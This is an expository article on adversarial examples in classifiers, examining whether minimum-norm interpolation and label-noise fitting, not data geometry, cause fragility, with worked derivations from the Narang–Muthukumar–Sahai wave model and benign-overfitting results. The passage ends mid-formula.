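# Estimation error as a cause of adversarial examples, and whether changing how models learn can make them robust

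## Adversarial examples, interpolation and the question of cause

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that an otherwise accurate machine-learning model gets it wrong, even though the right answer hasn't changed. The idea is older than modern neural networks. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) traces it to spam filters, which senders evaded by adding characters to their emails. The name comes from Szegedy and colleagues, who fooled the best image-recognition networks of their day with changes that people could not see. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some think the data, or the geometry of the problem, make every classifier vulnerable. Others think the cause is the procedure that turns data into a classifier. *Classification and Adversarial examples in an Overparameterized Linear Model* (Narang, Muthukumar and Sahai, 2021) calls this the estimation-centric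 explanation.

The usual test case is CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each image measures 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has red, green and blue intensities, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers, each on a scale from 0 to 255. In the most common test, the attacker may change all 3,072 numbers, but none by more than 8 steps. Researchers call this limit the perturbation radius and write it as 8/255. The largest change to any single number is the perturbation's $\ell_\infty$ norm. A cat photograph that the attacker has altered within this limit still looks like a cat, perhaps with faint grain, but an ordinarily trained network usually misclassifies it.

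Attacks on ordinarily trained models succeed almost every time. In April 2026, the RobustBench leaderboard included one such model for comparison, a convolutional network called WideResNet-28-10. It classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones. The second figure is its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still gets right under a stated attack and radius. The attack here is AutoAttack, which *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) describes as a widely accepted ensemble of four methods. An image counts as safe only if all four fail. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports the same test on two undefended face classifiers, at almost the same radius, and their accuracy fell from about 95% to zero. *AGC* (2026) reports an attack on a version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, whose average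 accuracy over eight data sets fell from 53.2% to 0.4%. The paper gives the radius as 1.0, which is not directly comparable to 8/255.

A robust accuracy above zero calls for more caution, because an attack can fail to find adversarial examples that exist. One defended model on the RobustBench leaderboard scored 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% once evaluators adapted the attack to the model's design. The leaderboard paper, *RobustBench*, invites outside researchers to submit adapted attacks for this reason. The leaderboard's top entry scores 73.71%.

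### Clean risk and adversarial risk

Write $X$ for a random test input, $Y$ for its label, $f$ for the classifier and $\varepsilon$ for the perturbation radius. The clean risk is the probability of an error on an unaltered input. The adversarial risk is the probability that an error lies somewhere within reach:

$$R(f)=\Pr\big[f(X)\neq Y\big]$$

$$R_\varepsilon(f)=\Pr\big[\text{some } x' \text{ with } \|x'-X\|\le\varepsilon \text{ has } f(x')\neq Y\big]$$

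*Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) gives the general form, in which the adversary picks the perturbation with the largest loss. The formulas above are the case where every error has a loss of 1. $Y$ stays fixed while the input changes, which makes sense only if the radius is too small to change what the input really shows.

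An input can count against $f$ in two ways: $f$ is already wrong about it, or $f$ is right about it but wrong about some neighbour. The two cases exclude each other, so

$$R_\varepsilon(f)=R(f)+\Pr\big[f(X)=Y \text{ and some } x' \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ has } f(x')\neq f(X)\big].$$

*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) credits this decomposition of adversarial risk to earlier work by Zhang and colleagues and by Bungert and colleagues. For the ordinary network on the leaderboard, 5.22 percentage points of the adversarial risk are errors on unaltered images, and the other 94.78 come from images the network classified correctly until an attack altered them.

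The formula also explains how a classifier can be highly accurate yet totally fragile. Clean risk depends on the probability of the region where the classifier makes errors, while adversarial risk depends on how close that region is to other inputs. The region can be so thin that random test inputs almost never fall in it, yet close enough to nearly every input for an adversarial perturbation to reach it.

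### How a learner arrives at one function

An estimator, such as least-squares line fitting, is a rule that turns a training sample into a fitted function. Modern neural networks are often overparameterized, meaning that they have more adjustable parameters than training examples. Many different parameter settings then interpolate the data, meaning that they reproduce every training label exactly or nearly so. These settings all have the same training error, so which one the network ends up with depends on the training algorithm. The algorithm tends to produce certain settings even though nobody programmed it to prefer them, and researchers call this tendency its implicit bias.

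Linear regression is the cleanest case. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai (2026) recall the standard result that gradient descent, which reduces training error step by step, ends at the minimum-norm interpolator if it starts from zero and takes small enough steps. This interpolator is the exact fit whose coefficients have the smallest Euclidean norm. Gradient descent reaches it because each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the coefficients, so the coefficients are always a combination of training inputs, and only one exact fit has that form.

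A small calculation shows why this might matter for robustness. Suppose that inputs have 99 numbers, that the true label is half the first number, and that the other 98 are irrelevant. The only training example has 2 as its first number, 1 for all the rest, and a label of 1. The true rule fits it exactly. Gradient descent from zero also fits it exactly, but with coefficients proportional to the input, which are 2/102 for the first number and 1/102 for each of the others. On a test input whose first number is 2 and whose other numbers are 0, the true rule outputs 1 and the learned rule about 0.04, so both are correct if only the sign counts. An adversary has to move the first number by more than 2 to push the true rule below zero, but can do the same to the learned rule by moving every number by slightly more than 0.04, because the 98 small coefficients add up. Gradient descent therefore learned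 a rule that a change fifty times smaller can fool on this input, although the true rule fitted the training data just as well.

### Three sources of adversarial risk

Blaming the learner requires a benchmark to compare it with. For clean risk, the benchmark is the Bayes classifier, which outputs the more likely label at every input and so has the lowest clean risk that the data distribution permits. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) defines an adversarial Bayes classifier as one that minimizes adversarial risk. The two classifiers can differ, because the more likely label at a point may be a poor choice under attack if the other class is close by.

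Let $R_\varepsilon^*$ be the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier can have, $\mathcal F$ the model class (all the functions that the chosen architecture can represent), and $\hat f$ the function that training produced. Then

$$R_\varepsilon(\hat f)=\underbrace{R_\varepsilon^*}_{\text{unavoidable}}+\underbrace{\Big(\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}R_\varepsilon(f)-R_\varepsilon^*\Big)}_{\text{added by the class}}+\underbrace{\Big(R_\varepsilon(\hat f)-\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}R_\varepsilon(f)\Big)}_{\text{added by the learner}}$$

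This is always true because the intermediate terms cancel. Liu and colleagues prove a similar bound, in which a generalization error and an approximation error together limit how far adversarial risk can exceed the best achievable level. However, their learner minimizes adversarial risk on the training set, which an ordinary learner does not do. The last term includes any resulting increase in adversarial risk.

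The unavoidable term is positive when labels are ambiguous or when classes are so close together that a permitted change can move an input from one to another. It is probably positive on CIFAR-10. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, cite scaling work in which robust accuracy levels off near 90%, partly because some of the perturbed images fool people too. That plateau must be an extrapolation, since the best listed model scores below 74%.

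The estimation-centric explanation is a claim about the last term, namely that the class contained a robust and accurate function but the learner picked another one. RobustBench allows a rough estimate of this term's size. Its leaderboard lists a defended WideResNet-28-10, the same architecture as the ordinary network, at 67.73% robust accuracy. If the two networks share a model class and AutoAttack did not miss much, that class contains a function with an adversarial risk of about 32%. The ordinary network's adversarial risk is 100%, so about 68 percentage points of it would come from the learner.

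The defended network trained on 20 million additional synthetic images as well as on a different objective, so this result does not readily confirm the explanation. The phrase "added by the learner" covers both a poor choice rule and a sample too small for any rule to do well.

### The hypothesis and the causes it competes with

Narang and colleagues support a school of thought which holds that the model class contains a classifier that is both accurate and robust, and that ordinary training's failure to find it is "a consequence of suboptimalities in the estimation process". In their reading, most earlier accounts treat adversarial examples as an unavoidable consequence of some other factor, and they list four such factors. They build a model that is fragile even though none of the four is present.

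Of the candidate causes, high input dimension has the most geometric argument behind it. In a space with very many dimensions, almost every point can lie close to any region that holds a non-negligible share of the probability, and so close to some error. High dimension also strengthens the adversary. The 99-number calculation above is open to this objection, because the attacker could change 99 numbers and the learner had seen one example. Narang and colleagues consider such an adversary unreasonably powerful. In their model, the input is a single number, and the adversary can shift only that number. The many dimensions arise inside the model, which expands the input into sine and cosine waves.

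Another possible cause is misspecification, where the model class does not contain the true function. This would increase the term added by the model class. Misspecification cannot be the cause here because the true function is one of the waves available to the learner.

Label noise means training labels that differ from what the Bayes classifier would output. In their model every label is correct.

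The last candidate is sample size. Schmidt and colleagues argued in 2018 that learning a robust classifier can take far more data than learning an accurate one, so a network may be fragile merely because its training set was large enough for accuracy but not for robustness. Narang and colleagues answer that in their model, as the number of training examples grows without limit, clean risk goes to 0 and adversarial risk goes to 1. The case against sample size is less clear-cut than the cases against the other candidates, because the number of waves in the model grows faster than the number of examples, and the perturbation radius shrinks as examples are added. The data is therefore plentiful in absolute terms but not relative to the number of waves.

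Narang and colleagues do not list the best-known account that attributes adversarial examples to the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes fragility to patterns that do predict the label but that a small change to the input can reverse. Narang and colleagues treat these findings as compatible with their own, and Ilyas and colleagues allow that other causes may contribute alongside the one they found.

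Narang and colleagues call their hypothesis "an optimistic one" because of the remedy it implies. If geometry makes adversarial examples inevitable, no training method will remove them. If the model class contains no robust function, researchers need a better architecture, and if the sample is too small, they need more data. But if the class already contains a robust function that the learner fails to select, changing the learning procedure could be enough, though the existence of such a function does not guarantee that any practical procedure will find it.

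More recent theory gives the optimistic reading some support. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) compares estimators by the minimax rate, the fastest rate at which any estimator can reduce the worst-case adversarial risk as the amount of data grows. Highly interpolating estimators do not achieve this rate. Another estimator could achieve it with the same amount of data, so neither the distribution nor the sample size explains the gap. The result concerns regression, where the output is a number, and does not automatically apply to classifiers.

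Where the estimation-centric explanation ends is partly a matter of definition, as label noise shows. Suppose the true rule is robust and lies in the class, but a few training labels are wrong and the learner bends its function to fit them. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra had already shown in 2018 that interpolation can produce adversarial examples in this way. Narang and colleagues call that work pioneering but distinguish theirs from it, because the earlier result depends on noise. Yet a learner that didn't fit the wrong labels could have kept the robust function, so the damage comes from the term the learner added, and many readers would call that an estimation failure. Excluding noise helps Narang and colleagues show that the choice among exact fits can do harm even when no labels are wrong, but it does not show that fitted noise is a different kind of problem.

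The estimation-centric explanation is harder to separate from the sample-size explanation. Ranade and Sahai study a linear problem with no label noise, in which one linear rule predicts every training and test label exactly. The learned predictors are combinations of training examples, so they retain a component along irrelevant directions. This component barely affects predictions on random test inputs, but an adversary can align a perturbation with it, so test error can become small well before the predictor stops being fragile. The learner picks a fragile function although a robust one exists, as the estimation-centric explanation requires, but the remedy in their analysis is more training samples, as the sample-size explanation would suggest.

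## How minimum-norm interpolation produces an accurate but fragile classifier

The main theoretical support for the estimation-centric explanation is a model simple enough to solve by hand. Narang and colleagues take inputs to be single numbers between −1 and 1, all with the label +1. The correct classifier is therefore constant, so no perturbation can change its output. The $n$ training points, $x_i=-1+2i/n$, are spaced $2/n$ apart. Test inputs are drawn uniformly from the same interval.

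This would be trivial for a learner that could only fit constants. The learner here has about $B=n^p$ features to combine, with $p>1$, so it has more features than training points. One feature is a constant, and the rest are sine and cosine waves whose frequencies $m$ run from 1 to $B/2$. The fitted function is

$$f(x)=s+\sum_{m=1}^{B/2}\big(a_m\cos(m\pi x)+c_m\sin(m\pi x)\big)$$

and the predicted label is the sign of $f(x)$. The theory also covers labels that alternate between +1 and −1 like the sign of a sine wave, as long as its frequency is low enough and the features change to match. The constant label keeps the algebra short.

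Many choices of coefficients make $f$ equal 1 at every training point. The learner takes the one with the smallest weighted norm, which means that it minimizes

$$\frac{2s^2}{\lambda_1}+\frac{1}{\lambda_L}\sum_{m}\big(a_m^2+c_m^2\big)$$

The larger a feature's weight, the less a given coefficient on it adds to the norm. The constant feature has weight $\lambda_1=n^{p-q}$, and each wave has weight $\lambda_L$ of about $1-n^{-q}$, which approaches 1 as $n$ grows. (The 2 is there because Narang and colleagues scale the constant feature to have the same average square as a wave.) Gradient descent from zero reaches the same fit if each feature is first multiplied by the square root of its weight.

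The exponent $q$ controls how strongly the learner favours the true answer. At $q=p$, the constant has no advantage over any single wave. Its advantage grows as $q$ decreases, and the rest of the analysis depends on whether it is large enough.

### Waves that match the constant at every training point

With $n=100$, neighbouring training points are 0.02 apart. The wave $\cos(100\pi x)$ completes one cycle every 0.02, so it equals 1 at every training point and −1 halfway between them. At the training points, this wave is identical to the constant 1, and so are $\cos(200\pi x)$, $\cos(300\pi x)$ and so on.

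Signal-processing engineers call such functions aliases, meaning different signals that agree at every moment of measurement. Someone who looks at a clock once every twelve hours always sees the hands in the same position and can't tell whether the clock is running. With $p=2$ there are about 10,000 features, the frequencies go up to 5,000, and the constant has 50 aliases. In general it has $N=B/(2n)$ aliases. If $n$ is odd, every second alias equals −1 instead of +1 at all the training points, and giving it a negative coefficient has the same effect.

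Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019) introduced this view of overparameterized regression in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*. They treat having more features than examples as the same problem as sampling a signal too rarely to tell its frequencies apart. They found that minimum-norm fitting lets the true signal "bleed" into its aliases, but that many aliases can also spread noise so thinly that it does little harm to average error. The model of Narang and colleagues has no noise, so the aliases only take signal away.

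### Solving for the fit

The problem has about 10,000 unknown coefficients when $n=100$ and $p=2$, but nearly all of them are zero in the minimum-norm solution. An exact fit must average 1 over the $n$ training points. Every sine wave averages to zero there, and so does every cosine wave that is not an alias, so the constant and the aliases must supply the whole average. Each of these functions has the same value at every training point, so if their sum averages 1, it equals 1 at each point. The other waves must then sum to zero at the training points, and removing them leaves an exact fit with a smaller norm.

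That leaves the height $s$ of the constant and the coefficients of the $N$ aliases. The aliases all have the same weight, and for a given total the sum of squares is smallest when the shares are equal, so each alias gets the same coefficient $b$. The whole problem is now

$$\min_{s,\,b}\ \frac{2s^2}{\lambda_1}+\frac{N b^2}{\lambda_L}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad s+Nb=1$$

At the minimum, moving a tiny amount of height from the constant to an alias cannot change the cost. This requires $4s/\lambda_1=2b/\lambda_L$. Substituting $b=2s\lambda_L/\lambda_1$ into the constraint gives

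$$s=\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1+2N\lambda_L}\approx\frac{1}{1+n^{q-1}},\qquad b=\frac{1-s}{N}$$

Lemma 1 of the paper has $\sqrt2\lambda_1$ in the denominator where it should have $\lambda_1$, so its coefficients don't quite give an exact fit. A later appendix has the right constants, and the error doesn't affect the limiting results.

The threshold is $q=1$ because $s$ depends on how the constant's weight compares with the combined weight of all its aliases. The constant has weight $n^{p-q}$, and the aliases together have weight of about $n^{p-1}$. As $n$ grows, $s$ therefore approaches 1 if $q$ is below 1 and 0 if $q$ is above 1. Even when $s$ approaches 0, the constant may still have a much larger weight than any single alias.

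With $n=100$, $p=2$ and $q=1.5$, for example, the constant has ten times the weight of a wave. The correct function is the constant alone, which fits the data perfectly with a squared norm of 0.2. Using only the 50 aliases, each at a height of 1/50, gives a squared norm of about 0.02, because the squares of many small coefficients add up to little. The learner selects the mixture with the smallest squared norm, which is slightly lower still. Only 9% of this mixture is the constant, and its squared norm is one eleventh that of the correct function.

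### A spike with a dip beside it

Robustness depends on the shape of the alias part between the training points. All $N$ aliases peak together at each training point, where they add up to $1-s$. A short distance away, their phases differ and they mostly cancel. But in a region just beside each peak, more of them are negative than positive, and their sum drops below zero.

The exact sum is a standard one from Fourier analysis. Writing $\theta=n\pi x$ for a training point at $x=0$,

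$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\cos(k\theta)=\frac12\left(\frac{\sin\big((N+\tfrac12)\theta\big)}{\sin(\theta/2)}-1\right)$$

The fraction on the right is the Dirichlet kernel. When $N$ is large, the average of the aliases close to a training point is approximately $\sin(u)/u$, where $u=N\theta$. This function equals 1 at $u=0$, crosses zero at $u=\pi$ and reaches its lowest value, about −0.217, at $u\approx4.49$. It then keeps oscillating with smaller and smaller swings. The lowest value of the whole fit is therefore about

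$$f_{\min}\approx s-0.217\,(1-s)$$

which is negative when $s$ is below about 0.18. (The experimental section of the paper prints a plus sign in this formula, but the threshold of about 1/6 that it goes on to derive needs the minus.) Above that value of $s$, the constant part lifts even the deepest dip above zero and the classifier makes no errors at all. Below it, there is a small region of wrong answers on each side of every training point.

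Narang and colleagues relate the dips to the Gibbs phenomenon, the overshoot that appears when a limited number of waves approximates a sudden jump. The minimum-norm fit is close to a row of isolated spikes, one per training point, and a sum of waves of limited frequency can't form a spike without dips next to it.

### A worked example

The table compares two values of $q$ for $n=100$ and $p=2$, using the exact formulas with 50 aliases. Regression error is the average squared difference between $f(x)$ and the correct value of 1, so a function that always output 0 would have an error of 1.

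| | $q=0.5$ | $q=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the constant relative to a wave | about 1,100 | about 10 |
| Constant part of the fit, $s$ | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Lowest value of the fit | 0.90 | −0.12 |
| Regression error | 0.007 | 0.83 |
| Clean classification error | 0 | 1.7% |
| Adversarial error at radius $1/n$ | 0 | 100% |

At $q=0.5$ the aliases add only a faint ripple, and the fit stays between 0.90 and 1. At $q=1.5$ the fit rises to 1 in a narrow spike at each training point and is nearly flat at about 0.08 between them. This fit estimates the constant 1 very poorly, but its sign is correct almost everywhere.

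The deepest point of each dip is about 0.0003 from its training point, while the next training point is 0.02 away. The largest region of wrong answers lies between about 0.0002 and 0.0004 from the training point. A second, shallower dip farther out goes just below zero. Together these regions take up 1.7% of the interval, so a random test input rarely lands in one.

An adversary can move any test input into a dip, because every test input is within 0.01 of its nearest training point and the adversary may move it by up to $1/n = 0.01$. This changes the input by at most half a percent of its range, and the correct label stays +1.

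The gap between the two errors widens as the training set grows. With 10,000 training points and the same exponents, the clean error is about 0.2% and the adversarial error is still 100%.

### Why the clean error stays so low

That a fit can be useless for regression and good for classification is an earlier discovery. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, proved it for a linear model whose features are independent Gaussian variables. They describe a fitted function with two numbers. Survival, $\mathrm{SU}$, is the fraction of the true coefficient that remains after fitting. Contamination, $\mathrm{CN}$, is the typical size of what all the irrelevant features add to a prediction on a test input. When one feature determines the output, the two errors are

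$$\text{regression error}=(1-\mathrm{SU})^2+\mathrm{CN}^2$$

$$\text{classification error}=\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{SU}}{\mathrm{CN}}\right)$$

Regression needs survival near 1 and contamination near 0, but classification only needs survival to be much larger than contamination, because shrinking a prediction towards zero doesn't change its sign. Survival can therefore shrink to 0 as $n$ grows, and the classifier will still approach perfect accuracy if contamination shrinks faster.

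In the wave model, survival is $s$ and the contamination comes from the aliases. At $q=1.5$ in the worked example, both are about 0.09. The clean error is 1.7%, because most of the contamination is in the spikes, where it is large but positive and so pushes the prediction in the right direction. If the contamination followed a bell curve instead, it would exceed the signal and flip the sign on about 16% of test inputs.

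Narang and colleagues call this concentration around the training points spatial localization. It makes their model more accurate than one with independent features. Muthukumar and colleagues found that with independent features, when a single feature is favoured, classification succeeds only up to $q=(p+1)/2$, and above that value the classifier does no better than guessing. For the wave model, they could guarantee success only up to the same value and left open what happened beyond it. Narang and colleagues then showed that classification with waves succeeds up to $q=p$.

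Localization also makes the fragility hard to notice. In a model with spread-out contamination, a weak signal soon shows up as ordinary test error. Here the errors are confined to regions so small that a clean test set of a few dozen inputs could miss them, even though every input is close to one of these regions.

### Three regimes

The limiting errors as $n$ grows depend only on where $q$ falls:

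| Weight exponent | Regression error | Clean classification error | Adversarial error at radius $1/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q<1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $1<q<p$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $q>p$ | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |

The middle row is the result that Narang and colleagues set out to show. For $q$ above $p$, their table gives a clean error of 1/2, but on the grid that value holds only at $q=p$. For larger $q$, the constant becomes negligible compared with even a single alias. $f$ then has the same sign as the alias sum, which is negative on three quarters of the interval.

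In this model, the classifier is fragile exactly where regression fails, because both depend on whether the constant survives, which changes at $q=1$. The constant's survival explains fragility more specifically than interpolation or overparameterization does, since the models in the first row of the table have both properties and are perfectly robust in the limit.

The effect can take a lot of data to appear, which the limits don't show. The fit goes negative once $n^{q-1}$ exceeds about 4.6, which takes roughly 21 training points at $q=1.5$ but more than four million at $q=1.1$. The classifier is robust below this threshold and its adversarial error jumps to 1 above it, so within this family of models, collecting more data can make a robust classifier fragile.

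The adversary's radius matters as much as the sample size. In the worked example, an adversary limited to changes of 0.001 instead of 0.01 can reach an error from only about 17% of test inputs. Narang and colleagues prove more generally that if the radius shrinks in proportion to $1/B$, the width of the fastest wave, the adversarial error goes to 0 for every $q$ below $p$. The model is robust only to changes much smaller than the distance between training points.

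### Whether the loss function is responsible

Classifiers don't usually learn by fitting labels of +1 with squared error, so the fragile fit might be an artefact of that loss. Muthukumar and colleagues studied this for Gaussian features by comparing minimum-norm interpolation with the hard-margin support vector machine (SVM), the linear classifier that keeps all training points as far as possible from the decision boundary. Gradient descent on the logistic loss, a standard loss for classification, converges to the SVM's boundary when the classes are separable. They proved that with enough overparameterization, the SVM and the minimum-norm interpolator are the same function with high probability. They had first noticed the match in plots of wave features on a regular grid, with 32 training points and 16,384 features.

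In the model of Narang and colleagues, an SVM learns exactly the same fragile function as minimum-norm interpolation. The SVM requires $f$ to be at least 1 at each training point instead of exactly 1, so the average of $f$ over the training points must be at least 1. The constant and the aliases still have to supply all of that average, and they do so with the smallest norm when the average is exactly 1.

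An SVM can be fragile even though it maximizes a margin, because the margin is a distance between lists of feature values, while the adversary changes $x$. A large margin in feature space can correspond to a tiny distance in the input. In the worked example, the fastest wave completes a full cycle every 0.0004, so moving $x$ by 0.0002 takes that wave from its peak of 1 to its lowest value of −1. The same move changes many other features nearly as much.

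### Random training points and other features

The model's least realistic assumption is that the training points lie on an exact grid. If they fall at random, no wave matches the constant at every point, so the derivation above no longer works. Narang and colleagues ran simulations with randomly placed points and saw the same spikes and dips. Adversarial examples appeared at about the same signal strength as on the grid, though the transition was more gradual.

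The adversarial error now levels off below 1. If every training point has a dip close by on each side, a test input is safe only when no training point lies within $1/n$ of it. Each training point lies outside that window with probability $1-1/n$, so all of them do with probability $(1-1/n)^n$, which tends to $1/e$. The adversarial error should therefore approach $1-1/e$, or about 63%, as it does in the simulations. This calculation is a heuristic, since nobody has proved that the dips always appear.

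For random points, there is a proof that the classifier can be accurate. *Harmless interpolation in regression and classification with structured features* (McRae, Karnik and colleagues, 2021) shows that classification can succeed where regression fails for a broad family of features that includes waves. Its conditions are stricter than on the grid, where any $p$ above 1 is enough. For waves, the proof requires the number of features to grow at least as fast as $n^2$. A plausible reason is that the closest two of $n$ random points are typically only about $1/n^2$ apart, so slow waves take nearly the same values at both. The paper does not study adversaries, so the claim that the classifier is fragile on random points still rests on simulations and the heuristic.

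Narang and colleagues also replaced the waves with Legendre polynomials, a standard family of polynomials on the same interval. The learned function again had a spike at each training point and dips next to it. Clean error fell as $n$ grew, and adversarial examples appeared after a similar transition. The effect is therefore unlikely to be specific to sines and cosines, although there is no theorem for polynomials. Narang and colleagues say in their introduction that the findings extend to inputs with more than one dimension, but the experiments they describe are all one-dimensional.

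### Random mixtures of waves

Another extension is a little closer to a neural network. Each feature is a random mixture of all $B$ waves, with Gaussian mixing coefficients whose variances are the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_L$. Narang and colleagues call these random-Fourier-sum features. This setup resembles a network that computes the waves, mixes them in a layer that stays at its random starting values, and trains only its last layer. Every feature contains a little of the true constant and a lot of irrelevant waves.

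The number of random features, $d$, can differ from the number of waves. When $d$ is much larger than $B$, the random mixing averages out and the learner behaves as if it had the original waves. Narang and colleagues prove that both the clean and the adversarial error then converge to those of the wave model when $q>1$. The proof needs an enormous number of features, and for $p=2$ its guarantee for clean error requires $d$ to grow faster than $n^{11}$. In simulations with 40 training points, the errors approached their limits with far fewer features, so the proof probably requires many more than the model needs.

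The simulations also produced double descent, a pattern that neural networks often show. Test error peaked when the number of features was close to the number of training examples, then fell as more features were added. The extra features reduced regression, classification and adversarial error, but only to the level of the wave model, which is still totally fragile when $q$ is above 1.

When $d$ is instead much smaller than $B$ but still larger than $n$, the errors occur in different places. The learner can no longer isolate the aliases, so the fit picks up waves of all frequencies, and their contributions don't cancel between training points. Narang and colleagues measured how far misclassified test inputs were from the nearest training point in a model with 30 training points and 901 waves. The errors clustered tightly around the training points when there were many random features, but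 were as likely to be far from a training point as near one when there were very few. Adversarial examples occurred in both cases.

The dip beside a training point is only one way for a weak signal to cause fragility. With few random features, the signal is weak and the contamination is irregular, so the contamination exceeds the signal in some places. Narang and colleagues leave a mathematical analysis of this case to future work. This case may be more relevant to image classifiers, because an attacker who changes each colour value by at most 8/255 can't usually turn a test photograph into a near-copy of a training photograph.

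### Where the blame falls

The fragility in this model comes from minimizing a norm that is smaller for a combination of 50 aliases than for the correct constant function. Interpolation alone can't be the cause, because the constant function also interpolates the training data and is robust to every perturbation. Choosing the smallest norm isn't a problem in itself either, because with $q$ below 1 the same procedure finds a function very close to the constant. Fragility caused by the choice of norm is what the estimation-centric explanation proposes, and the model is a proof that it can occur.

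To fix this by reweighting the features, a learner would have to know which feature needs the extra weight. In the worked example, the constant is the right answer and already has ten times the weight of any wave, but that isn't enough to make the classifier robust.

More data would also help if the features stayed the same. With the 10,000 features and the weights from the fragile case, but 500 training points instead of 100, the finer grid rules out all but 10 of the aliases. The constant part of the fit rises from 0.09 to 0.33, the fit's lowest value becomes about 0.15, and the classifier no longer makes any errors, with or without an adversary. In the limit that Narang and colleagues study, new waves are added as the data grows, and their aliases replace those that the data has ruled out, so the sample-size explanation fits this model too.

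Although the radius shrinks, the adversarial error in the middle regime also goes to 1 at any fixed radius, because a larger radius can only help the adversary. The more serious restriction is that the radius is always at least half the gap between training points, so the adversary can reach the neighbourhood of a training point from anywhere. A modest number of examples makes that gap small in one dimension, but examples with 3,072 input numbers stay far apart even in a large data set, and the proof does not cover that case.

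The features are also fixed before training starts. Narang and colleagues compare their model to a network whose early layers are random and which learns only the final linear combination. An ordinary network learns its features too, which could raise or lower the relative weight of the robust pattern, and a model with fixed weights can't predict which.

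## What fitting noisy labels does to robustness

The wave model contains no wrong labels, but real training sets do, and an interpolating learner reproduces every one of them. Even so, its clean risk often stays close to the best achievable, a combination theorists call benign overfitting. In *Benign overfitting in classification*, Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022) observed that a ResNet, a common type of image network, overfits benignly on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Even when overfitting is benign, the learned function still gives the wrong labels at the mislabeled training points, and an adversary can search for them.

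### A small region of error around each wrong label

*Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) constructs a classifier that shows how this works. It takes a weighted vote among the $k$ training examples nearest to an input, and an example's weight grows without limit as its distance from the input shrinks to zero. Exactly at a training point, that point's own label wins, so the classifier interpolates, but a little farther away the neighbours outvote it.

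Suppose inputs have two coordinates, each vote is weighted by one over the square root of its distance, and one of the 100 nearest examples has the wrong label. If the distance to the 101st example is 1, the other 99 votes have a total weight of about 132. The classifier therefore predicts the wrong label only within about 0.00006 of the mislabeled example. If $k$ grows at a suitable rate as the number of training examples $n$ grows, the classifier is consistent, which means that its clean risk approaches that of the Bayes classifier.

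Each wrong label thus has a small region of wrong answers around it, which Belkin and colleagues call a basin. The number of basins grows in proportion to $n$, so their total probability can approach zero only if the average basin shrinks faster than $1/n$. As $n$ grows, the basins also end up close to every input.

The theorem assumes that inputs come from a closed and bounded region, that every part of this region has some probability, and that a label anywhere in it has some chance of being wrong. Pick any distance $\varepsilon$, however small. Once $n$ is large enough, every point in the region is very likely to be within $2\varepsilon$ of a point where the interpolating classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier. The proof takes four steps:

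1. Cover the region with finitely many balls of radius $\varepsilon$, which is possible because the region is closed and bounded.
2. Each training example has a positive chance of landing in a given ball with a wrong label. With enough examples, every ball very probably contains at least one such example.
3. The classifier interpolates, so it gives the wrong answer at each of these examples.
4. Every point in the region is within $\varepsilon$ of the centre of some ball, and that centre is within $\varepsilon$ of a wrong answer.

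For example, suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 5% of labels are wrong, and the range is divided into ten equal intervals. The probability that a training example falls in a given interval and has a wrong label is 0.005. With 2,000 examples, the chance that a given interval contains no wrong label is about 0.00004, so the chance that every interval contains at least one is above 99.9%. Every input is then within 0.1 of an error, although only about 100 of the 2,000 labels are wrong.

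The proof's only assumption about the classifier is that it interpolates. Consistency matters only for the other half of the result, that clean error vanishes. Belkin and colleagues point out that neural networks similarly tolerate random changes to their inputs but fail when an attacker searches for errors systematically. However, their theorem doesn't specify how large $n$ must be, and the number of balls needed to cover a region grows exponentially with its dimension.

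### How many wrong labels it takes

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, put a number on it for data that forms clusters. Suppose that $K$ balls of radius $\varepsilon/2$ together hold a share $c_1$ of the probability, that each ball holds at least $c_2/K$, and that all points in a ball have the same true label. Someone then flips each training label independently with probability $\eta$. If

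$$n\ \ge\ \frac{K}{\eta\,c_2}\,\ln\frac{K}{\alpha},$$

then with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every classifier that fits the flipped labels has an adversarial risk of at least $c_1$ at radius $\varepsilon$.

The probability that a training example falls in a given ball and has a flipped label is at least $\eta c_2/K$. The probability that none of the $n$ examples does so is at most $e^{-n\eta c_2/K}$, which is at most $\alpha/K$ by the condition on $n$. Summing over the $K$ balls, the probability that any of them lacks a flipped example is at most $\alpha$. Two points in the same ball are at most $\varepsilon$ apart, so an adversary can move any input in a ball to the flipped example there.

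With ten equally likely clusters that cover all the data, $\alpha$ at 5% and a noise rate of 1%, the formula gives a sample size of about 5,300. About 53 of those examples have wrong labels, which is enough for an adversarial risk of 100%. At a noise rate of 0.1%, the formula gives a sample ten times as large but still with about 53 wrong labels, so the number of wrong labels matters more than their share.

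Real data may not form tight clusters that each belong to one class. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed both assumptions. Take any bounded region $C$ that holds a share $\mu(C)$ of the probability, and let $N$ be the smallest number of balls of radius $\varepsilon/2$ that cover it. If

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{8N}{\mu(C)\,\eta}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\alpha},$$

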